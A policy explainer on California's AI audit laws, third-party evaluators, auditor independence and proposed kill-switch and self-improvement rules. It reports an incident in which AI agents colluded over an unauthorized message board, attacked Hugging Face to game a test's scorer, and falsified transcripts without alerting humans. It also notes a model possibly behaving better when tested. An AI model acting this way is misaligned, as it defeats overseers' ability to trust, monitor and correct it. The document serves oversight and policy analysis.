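METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. It found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so an answer of "unlikely" might have meant 1% or 49%. Five employees initially gave a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic went back to them for clarification. METR received only summaries of those conversations.

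Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) noted in the summary of its original review that the report had nevertheless counted that person as a no. No outsider could have found this error from the published report, and Anthropic was expected to correct it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. If Anthropic had announced only that outside reviewers agreed with its conclusion, the announcement would have been true but would have omitted METR's criticism of the evidence, which was the most useful part of the review.

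Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and, because the arrangement was still a pilot, veto publication, but it did neither. METR could say that a review was under way and disclose any redactions, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would produce meaningful oversight. The veto is a good reason for doubt, even though Anthropic didn't use it. A less confident company might have used it, and so might Anthropic if the findings had been worse.

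METR had more information in some of its other reviews. For a 2025 pilot, it read internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. In early 2026 it read an unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and commented on the passages that Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was concerned that the model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment.

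### Where an audit report goes

Larkfield finishes its audit in November 2029 and sends Halden a report that lists the missing test and the interview Halden refused. Neither law requires Halden to publish the report, file it with the state or even show it to its board.

Larkfield may not be able to publish the report itself. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted text on CalMatters has no such clause, so whether Larkfield can publish depends mainly on the contract and on trade secret law. Halden will almost certainly ask for a nondisclosure agreement.

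California officials and people suing Halden could still obtain the report, but only after somebody suspects a problem. If someone accuses Larkfield of misconduct, GovOps can demand the information it reasonably needs to investigate, which might include the report. The Attorney General could seek it while investigating Halden under SB 53, and a plaintiff's lawyers could seek it in a lawsuit against Halden.

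The public can look up Larkfield in the state registry but won't find a list of its clients or anything it discovered about them.

If Larkfield is also an IVO, its yearly report to the state won't help the resident either, because the final text in GovBuddy requires the report to describe only Larkfield itself. She could read everything California publishes about Larkfield and still not know that Halden skipped a test.

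She may learn more from the yearly audit report that Illinois law requires Halden to publish, if it covers the same framework and release. Illinois law will therefore make public some information about the largest developers that California's laws don't. It doesn't cover smaller companies or audits of compliance with other California laws.

### The secrecy criticism

If Halden's model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, most of the victims will have had no access to Larkfield's report. Critics of private audits can reasonably ask what the public gains when only the audited company gets the results.

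Halden could also commission three audits and publish only the best one, or quote a favorable sentence from a report that also lists 11 gaps in the evidence. SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, which should deter the worst examples. But it doesn't require them to mention unfavorable audits, and it doesn't apply to the small company that runs a homework chatbot.

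Under the California scheme, a company can advertise an IVO's assessment, and offer an audit as evidence in court, without first publishing what the auditor found. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper discusses such assessments generally, but its warning applies to this part of the scheme.

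Secrecy also makes audits less useful to legislators. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later laws. Audit reports could be some of the best evidence. But if six developers had each neglected their defenses against model theft, each auditor might know about only one or two of them, and the Legislature might not know about any.

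Developers have several good replies, though none of them justifies keeping everything private.

**Trade secrets.** An auditor may see how a company trains its models, which competitors would want to know. Even with gray-box access, evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and structure from the probabilities it assigns to words. An auditor that works for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. These are strong reasons to redact technical details, but not to hide the fact that Halden ran four tests instead of five.

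**Security.** A report that explains exactly how to get past Halden's filter would help criminals until Halden fixed it. In biology, the test questions and model answers can themselves be dangerous. Security testers have a reasonable solution. They tell the company first, give it time to fix the problem and publish later.

Halden's engineers may speak more freely to Larkfield if they don't expect their words to be published. California doesn't require Halden to have an audit, so the company could also respond to a publication rule by ordering a narrower audit or none. This is probably the best argument for the current laws, but it would be much weaker if the state made audits compulsory, because Halden could no longer avoid publicity by canceling the audit.

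**Stated limitations.** AB 1405 requires auditors to report what they could not see, so an auditor can't honestly present a limited inspection as a thorough one. This helps anyone who reads the report, such as a customer who insists on the full text. But the only guaranteed reader is Halden, which already knows about the missing interview because it refused it.

Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but conclude that such concerns don't come close to explaining how little companies disclose about outside assessments. Developers sometimes don't even name the assessor, though a name seems unlikely to help a terrorist or a competitor.

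### How financial audits compare

The public sees only a small part of a financial audit. A publicly traded American company must publish its yearly accounts along with its auditor's signed opinion, which is usually only a few pages long. The auditor's working papers and interview notes stay private, as do most of the small errors it found.

Investors still get more than the public would from Larkfield's audit of Halden. They can read the accounts and find out who checked them. The opinion also follows a standard form, so an unusual sentence stands out. Investors have some assurance about the private files too, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects a selection of audits. GovOps has no comparable routine inspection program.

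Readers can misunderstand a short public verdict. Many people believe that a clean opinion on a company's accounts rules out fraud, but financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no serious misstatement. Readers could just as easily take "complied with its framework" to mean that an AI system is "safe". A public statement about Halden should therefore include the audit's scope and main limitations, even if that makes it harder to quote.

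### Between secrecy and full publication

Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the audit report. The board, senior executives and in some cases the regulator would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one, and the public would get a standard summary. The auditor would attest that the summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. In Halden's case, the public might learn from the summary that the company has no record of one of five promised tests and that the auditor couldn't interview the responsible executive. The summary wouldn't have to describe the test.

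Another option is to send full reports only to the state. Officials could then notice when several developers had the same weakness, and companies would have less to fear from competitors. But the public would have to trust officials to act, and the state would hold a collection of documents that could attract hackers. California's rule for child safety audits of chatbots is a more limited version of this, since the Attorney General can obtain those audits only for cause.

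An auditor can also report on a company's redactions, as METR did with Anthropic's. Readers still can't see the missing text, but they can learn whether an independent person who has read it thinks the company had a good reason to remove it. Any developer could allow this now with little effort or expense.

The most ambitious proposal, GovAI's September 2026 paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could continuously examine a company's systems, staff and documents. They would start with how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do and whether its models behave as intended. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months and have clear routes for escalating serious concerns. The chief executives of some frontier companies have committed to hosting such evaluators.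 The value of those commitments will depend heavily on who can edit the reports.

GovOps could encourage more openness without a new law. The criteria in SB 813 are a minimum, so GovOps could also consider whether an applicant's standard contract lets it publish a summary, disclose redactions and say when a client refused access. Larkfield might welcome this, because it could tell Halden that those terms weren't negotiable. But Halden doesn't have to hire an IVO and could instead choose a registered auditor that promises to keep quiet. Only a publication duty on Halden itself would prevent that.

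## What does an independent investigation cost, and can a paid auditor be independent?

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of AI computing in six days, excluding salaries. A large developer could easily afford that. Finding enough people who can do the work is harder, and so is making sure that an auditor reports honestly on the company that chose and paid it. A large experiment with polluting factories in India suggests that rules of conduct like California's won't ensure honest reporting by themselves.

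### What METR was asked to do

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents like it, The Decoder reported. On 29 July, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access or to make so much public.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) list the seven questions they agreed to answer. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed.

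The agreement did not cover some questions that a compliance auditor would probably ask first, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose which period would be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

### Three visits

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent did and reasoned) that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They didn't receive the full message board until late on the last day, and they warned in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

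OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 August. They traced a sample of messages and found that most came from agents missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. On 15 August the investigators returned again and received almost 1,200 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked with a simple search that the investigators could check. They took a new sample of 100 messages and linked 99 to agents in the larger set of transcripts.

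If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators would also have missed that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which they learned only on the third visit. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but it could have refused.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It let the investigators quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning directly, so they paraphrased others. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

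### Using AI to read the records

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

The investigators ran 12 searches of the full set, each for one kind of behavior, such as trying to warn a human. Sol marked the relevant passages and rated their importance. Other Sol agents then studied the highest-rated passages and wrote up the results in well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could but had to accept much of it without checking.

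One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. Nearly all the others ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated. The investigators found no deception in Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed it. Using another company's model might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor.

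### What the investigators concluded

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Three to six of them considered alerting a human, but none tried.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. Many had been given impossible tasks and were trying to fake a pass. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, apparently meant for the automatic scorer rather than for people. The agents were wrong about the scoring, since OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts.

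The finding about the agents' motives shows what an outside investigation can add. A developer that thinks its agents only wanted the answers might just guard the answers better. The finding suggests also removing the impossible tasks, which made up 30% to 40% of the total by the test authors' estimate.

### What the $400,000 leaves out

OpenAI provided the computing as free credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news item on McNerney's website, presents the sum as an early sign of what verification under SB 813 could cost. The sum works out to about $300 per transcript. OpenAI's own cost was presumably lower, because credits count usage at the price customers pay.

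The figure leaves out several other costs:

- the pay of the three investigators, who also wrote and revised their report between visits;
- the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed, and of the staff who collected data and reviewed drafts;
- the work of CrowdStrike, a security company that checked key findings for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*;
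- unusually fast service, since OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

The investigators' pay was probably a small part of the total. METR had an operating budget of $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, and its website now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff. Assuming METR has grown since 2025, that suggests very roughly $300,000 per person a year. Three people working full time for four weeks would cost about $70,000, less than a fifth of the computing bill.

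### What yearly audits might cost

Developers and auditors rarely publish their prices, so the table uses assumed team sizes. Of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, the light audit is close to the lowest and the fuller audit is close to the second-lowest.

| | Light audit | Fuller audit |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 3 people for 2 months | 6 people for 5 months |
| Staff, at $25,000 per person per month | $150,000 | $750,000 |
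| AI computing | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Total for one developer | $200,000 | $1.15 million |
| Total for six developers | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| Full-time auditors needed for six developers | 3 | 15 |

The computing estimate for the fuller audit may be too high, because an auditor checking whether a developer ran five promised tests has far less to read than METR did. But that amount will grow as AI agents do more of the developers' work and leave longer records.

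Even the fuller audit would cost only about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer under SB 53. Staffing is a tighter limit than cost. Fifteen auditors would equal 60% of METR's listed technical staff, most of whom are presumably needed for research. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply of auditors among the four main challenges for frontier AI auditing, and Fortune also raised the problem of finding enough qualified people. Few of the many auditors at accounting firms can judge a test for biological weapons risk.

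Some of the best-known evaluators rely on donations. METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from one donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. The same donor gave Epoch, which runs AI benchmarks, $600,000 for computing in July, only 1.5 times as much as three investigators used in six days at OpenAI. Donors may not want to pay for routine audits of companies that can afford them, so most auditors will probably need to charge fees.

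### Would free credits break California's rules?

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that several labs also give it free access for research not tied to any particular evaluation.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach and generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

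California's laws allow market-rate fees but don't mention free computing. An example would be Halden, a hypothetical frontier developer, giving Larkfield Lab $400,000 in computing credits for an audit.

SB 813 does not define "payment". If Larkfield can use the credits only to audit Halden, they resemble a desk and files that a client lends for the job. If Larkfield can use leftover credits on other projects, they look more like a fee, which an IVO may accept at market rates.

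Continuing free access is a bigger problem. The law's independence criterion, in the text on GovBuddy, includes having "no operational or management dependence" on the company being assessed. If Larkfield ran half its research on Halden's free tokens, Halden could stop that research by withdrawing them, which looks like operational dependence even though no money has changed hands.

Because legislators removed "financial" dependence from the criterion, an evaluator that earns half its income from Halden's fees might qualify more easily than one that takes no money but uses Halden's tokens every day.

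AB 1405's exception for reasonable pay probably covers credits that Larkfield uses up during the audit. It doesn't cover free access for unrelated research, so Larkfield would have to ask whether that access would "reasonably be expected to impair" its independence (bill text on CalMatters). A single $400,000 gift, about 5% of METR's 2025 budget, probably wouldn't impair the independence of an organization of METR's size, but it might impair that of a 12-person lab.

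METR's investigation of OpenAI was probably not a covered AI audit, because it examined the agents' behavior, not whether OpenAI's controls complied with state law. But METR would face the question of independence under SB 813 if it applied to become an IVO.

GovOps could settle most of this in its criteria. It could require auditors to disclose the value of any free computing they receive, agree on the amount before starting and use it only for the audit. It should also state that free computing counts as a source of funding in an IVO's yearly report. Otherwise, an IVO could become dependent on free computing and still report no change in its funding.

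METR refused fees but still needed OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the admission makes the report more credible. But an investigator that needs a company's permission to investigate has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company doesn't pay its staff.

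### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured pollution on three visits and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

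Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Collecting and analyzing the samples cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, while the researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, whatever the auditors found.
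- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate ones 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing more honest firms.

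Plants under the new system also polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of plants' readings within the legal limit barely changed.

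The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure each one's effect. But reported pollution rose sharply when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the changes cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice about who audits whom.

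### Does Gujarat's experience apply to AI?

California's scheme resembles Gujarat's old one. In both, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor promises to be independent, and the state can remove a dishonest auditor but doesn't routinely check the work. Unlike California, Gujarat also limited how long an auditor could keep a client.

The AI market differs from Gujarat's in ways that could make auditors more honest. Gujarat's auditors sold a cheap, standard product, and most of their clients just wanted a passing report. AI evaluators are few and fairly well known, and a scandal could ruin one. Duflo and colleagues write that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight.

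Honesty is also harder to enforce in AI audits than in pollution audits. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. But two honest experts can disagree about whether an AI safety test was demanding enough, so a biased judgment is much easier to defend than a false reading.

Gujarat's regulator also received every audit report and could close a plant. Under SB 813 and AB 1405, the developer is the only party that must receive the auditor's report, so even an honest auditor would put less pressure on the developer to improve.

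### Enron and the rating agencies

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Challenging Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

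AB 1405 applies only part of this lesson. Under the bill, Larkfield can't audit a system it designed, but it could charge Halden $200,000 for an audit and $2 million for advice on an unrelated product, unless someone concludes that the larger contract would impair its independence. GovOps could remove this doubt by limiting how much other work an auditor may do for a company it audits.

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study comparing two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general persuaded rating agencies to take their fees upfront, so that an issuer couldn't withhold payment over a disappointing rating.

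SB 813 addresses the same problem by banning pay that depends on the result, but Halden can still hire a more lenient auditor next year.

### Stronger arrangements

**Assignment by the state.** If GovOps chose Halden's auditor, Larkfield would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat shows that a state can do this, but it had dozens of audit firms doing similar work, and California may have only a few that can examine a frontier model. Random assignment could send Larkfield's doctors to check defenses against model theft, or give Halden an auditor that also advises its main competitor. GovOps could draw from a short list of qualified auditors and let the developer reject one for a stated reason, though this would take time while the developer waited to release a model. Assignment also makes little sense while audits are voluntary, because a developer that disliked its auditor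 could cancel the audit.

Developers could pay a **pooled levy** into a state fund, which would then pay auditors at a fixed rate. Six fuller audits would cost $6.9 million under the assumptions above, and the state could divide the bill among developers according to their revenue. Auditors would no longer depend on a particular client for payment, but officials would have to set the rate. A low rate would encourage careless work, and a generous one wouldn't guarantee careful work, because an auditor could keep the money and do little. For this reason, the researchers in Gujarat combined the fixed fee with checks on the auditors' work. A levy would also need new legislation, since AB 1405's registration fees can cover only the cost of running the registry.

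**Mandatory rotation** after, say, five years would stop an auditor from treating one developer as a permanent source of income, and would bring in a new auditor who might notice what the last one missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting. An auditor who has to leave one client still wants to seem easygoing to the next. Rotation is also harder when the work is complicated. METR's investigators greatly changed their understanding of a single incident on each return visit, and a new auditor would have to learn a whole company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

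A second team could spot-check audits by repeating part of the work in a random sample, without warning the original auditor. If the state rechecked one in six of the fuller audits and repeated a third of the work in each, the checks would cost about $380,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that inspects American financial audits.

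The second team would need access to the developer's records, and some evidence might have changed since the audit. Repeating the work would also take up scarce experts' time. Firms competing for the same clients would be a poor choice because they might gain from criticizing a rival. Gujarat used engineering colleges that were not allowed to audit the plants in question, and California could use university researchers in much the same way.

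Spot checks are the easiest of these arrangements to add to California's voluntary scheme. GovOps could probably require IVO applicants to accept spot checks and to write the necessary access into their contracts with developers. It would have less power over other registered auditors, so a developer that wanted to avoid spot checks could hire one of them.

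## How is the state carrying out the laws, and could audits become mandatory?

Nine days after signing SB 813 and AB 1405, Governor Newsom gave GovOps much earlier deadlines for carrying them out than the statutes set. He also asked the agency how California could make outside checks of AI companies mandatory. In November 2026, GovOps recommended mandatory independent testing, which only the Legislature can impose. Newsom leaves office on 4 January 2027, so the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

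### The new deadlines

Under Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom issued on 18 September, GovOps must publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. It must open the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months before AB 1405's deadline.

AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors still begins on 1 January 2029. A governor can tell a state agency to work faster, but only the Legislature can change a date in a statute. Larkfield Lab, the hypothetical nonprofit, could therefore sell covered AI audits throughout 2028 without registering. It might register early to use its registration number in advertising, but it would then start paying the annual fee before its rivals had to.

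The May deadline for the criteria is tight because SB 813 takes effect only four months earlier, on 1 January 2027. By May, GovOps has to convene the working groups, consult outsiders and review existing standards. It can do some of this before January, but legislators had expected the work to take until the end of the year.

GovOps could miss the new deadlines without breaking a statute. The order's final clause bars anyone from enforcing it against the State of California in court. If GovOps had no criteria ready on 1 May, an auditor waiting to apply probably couldn't sue until SB 813's own deadline had passed. Becerra could also withdraw the order.

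Money may be a bigger problem than the law. California's budget year starts on 1 July, so any money Becerra adds for GovOps in his first budget would normally arrive two months after the IVO criteria are due. Unless legislators approve something sooner, GovOps will have to write the criteria with its current staff and money. Registration fees won't help, because auditors can't pay them until the registry opens. GovOps's other AI work includes a plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cloud, which is due to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

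The state is gaining some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. That office advised GovOps on its recommendations.

### Four proposals in the September order

Newsom gave GovOps until 16 November to judge whether several changes to state law would be feasible and effective, including at least these four:

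- Large frontier developers would have to place IVOs inside their labs for periodic audits and evaluations.
- Frontier developers would need independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments they file.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch", a way to shut them down, and an IVO would keep checking that it worked.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents, including ones like those of summer 2026.

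The first three would give IVOs work that no developer currently has to buy. An IVO based in the lab could also learn of problems much sooner than one that visits once a year. For example, if someone had told a resident evaluator at OpenAI about the warning signs that staff saw six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluator could have asked about them.

Under the proposal on safety documents, the verification would have followed standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization", so a private body, perhaps one the developer was paying, would have decided how strict the check should be.

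Testing a kill switch is harder than it sounds. An IVO could ask Halden, the hypothetical frontier developer, to shut down one model without warning. It would then time the shutdown, look for copies still running on other servers, and check whether Halden's own security tools had stopped working because they relied on the model. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement.

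The incident proposal addresses a gap in SB 53, which generally counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Without waiting for a new definition, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of losing control of models it was developing and failing to disclose this promptly, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026).

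### The November recommendations

Newsom released GovOps's 85-page response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, during a visit to Washington. It goes well beyond the four proposals. The table compares its main recommendations with existing law, and draws on the Governor of California's announcement and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprinted CalMatters article.

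| Subject | California law in December 2026 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large frontier developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards, with reference to national and international ones |
| Testing by outsiders | Voluntary for frontier developers | Mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| IVOs | GovOps designates them | The state licenses them and can revoke the license |
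| Emergency shutdown | No express power in SB 53 or SB 813 | Developers show that they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours |
| AI that designs its successor | No express limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state can cap the practice |
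| Whistleblowers | SB 53 protects certain employees | Protection extends to contractors and former employees |

None of this is law. GovOps can't require a developer to admit an evaluator or report an incident faster until legislators pass a bill and a governor signs it.

Four outside experts advised GovOps. Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, once ran the White House science office. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman worked at Google and Twitter before becoming the first White House chief digital officer. Gillian Hadfield co-invented regulatory markets.

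Hadfield's influence is easy to see. She and Jack Clark had proposed that the state set the standard, license private regulators and make companies hire them. McNerney and Fathom dropped most of that, but GovOps now wants to restore it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called the report "a full-throated endorsement of IVOs" and congratulated Hadfield by name. She had promoted SB 813 with him in 2025, so his praise and the report's support for IVOs are not independent evidence that the model works.

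GovOps also recommended restoring the state safety standards that McNerney had removed from SB 813 twelve weeks earlier, on 24 August. Its version improves on the September order, because an IVO would check a company against a standard it had not chosen itself. But the California Chamber of Commerce's earlier objection, that no small group of officials can judge every use of AI, applies again unless the standards cover only the most general dangers.

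It is unclear who would have to follow the standards. Newsom's office describes them as rules for "all AI companies", which would include a nine-person startup that sells hospital software. Other parts of the plan target frontier developers. According to the auditing nonprofit AVERI, GovOps would count a company as a large frontier developer if it invested enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap, because most of SB 53 would not apply today to a lab that had raised $4 billion from investors but sold nothing.

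### Who would choose and pay the auditors

GovOps recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer pick their own. Auditors had already provided some evidence for this change. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, noticed that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and who pays IVOs, and he found this encouraging. He may be right, because legislators can decide with the costs in front of them. But these decisions largely determine how free an auditor is to be honest, and an industry lobbyist will find it easier to change a point that GovOps left open than one on which it took a firm position.

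Losing a license under a mandatory scheme would hurt an IVO more than losing a designation under a voluntary one. Larkfield could keep its clients without its SB 813 designation, but if frontier developers could buy compulsory tests only from licensed IVOs, losing its license would end that business. That threat should make IVOs more careful. The state could be reluctant to revoke a license, though, because with only three or four capable IVOs in the market, doing so might leave a developer with nobody to test its next model.

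GovOps also suggests paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but this seems likely to raise too little. A 10% surcharge on the $6.9 million assumed earlier for auditing six developers would raise $690,000, less than twice the value of the computing that METR's investigators used in six days at OpenAI. A surcharge would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than of a quick one, so the state would have to set a minimum amount of work for each audit.

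### Emergency shutdown

The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. This power is narrower than the term "kill switch" implies, because the developer would make the first decision and state officials could not shut the system down themselves.

Bureau of AI's consultancy-style blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a law letting officials shut down AI systems in an emergency is easy to write but hard to use. Officials have to know what evidence justifies a shutdown and who can order it, and someone has to test the procedure beforehand. The post is right about the trigger. If the threshold were "imminent catastrophe", officials might wait too long, and if it were "suspicious behavior", a false alarm could lead them to interrupt a service that hospitals depend on.

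A shutdown power is also useful only once someone has traced an attack to a particular model. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took about nine days to connect the attack to its own models, and until then neither the company nor the state would have known which model to switch off. Better monitoring and faster incident reports would probably have helped more than a shutdown power. And a shutdown order can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

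Bullock had expected the section on kill switches to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice in it on designing emergency powers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, liked that the state could also order corrective action. That may be the more practical power, since Halden is much more likely to need an order to fix its monitoring than one to turn off its main product.

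### Limits on AI that builds its successor

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI designs more capable AI, which then does the same. GovOps uses the term for a model designing its own successor without human input. The fear is that models would improve faster than people could check them.

Some employees of frontier AI companies share this worry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI reports early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in current systems and warns that existing institutions aren't equipped for the problems RSI will create.

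GovOps wants the state to have the authority to cap automated AI research once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but expressly advised against using that authority yet. A campaign website, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, quotes this advice, but the campaigners want a cap immediately because they expect the danger to become clear only when it is too late to act.

A cap would stop useful research as well as dangerous research, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a lab is to the dangerous kind. But if officials must prove a risk of catastrophe before they can act, they depend on evidence that the developer holds. This is why the disclosure of computing power matters, and why AVERI agrees with GovOps that monitoring progress toward RSI should be the IVOs' first priority. An IVO could check Halden's figures against its electricity use and cloud bills, and ask which experiments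 had no human in charge.

California alone might also struggle to make a cap effective. Halden could move the research to a data center in another state and argue that California had no power over it. A cap tied to selling models in California would be harder to avoid, but it would not directly restrict a model that Halden kept for internal use.

### Reactions

Most of the available reactions come from the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise, so they are weak evidence of how widely people support the plan. AVERI and Woodside represent groups that already wanted more outside oversight. Bullock's comments are more informative because he called the report "excellent" but also named questions it left open and noted that the incident reporting rules will depend heavily on the wording of a bill.

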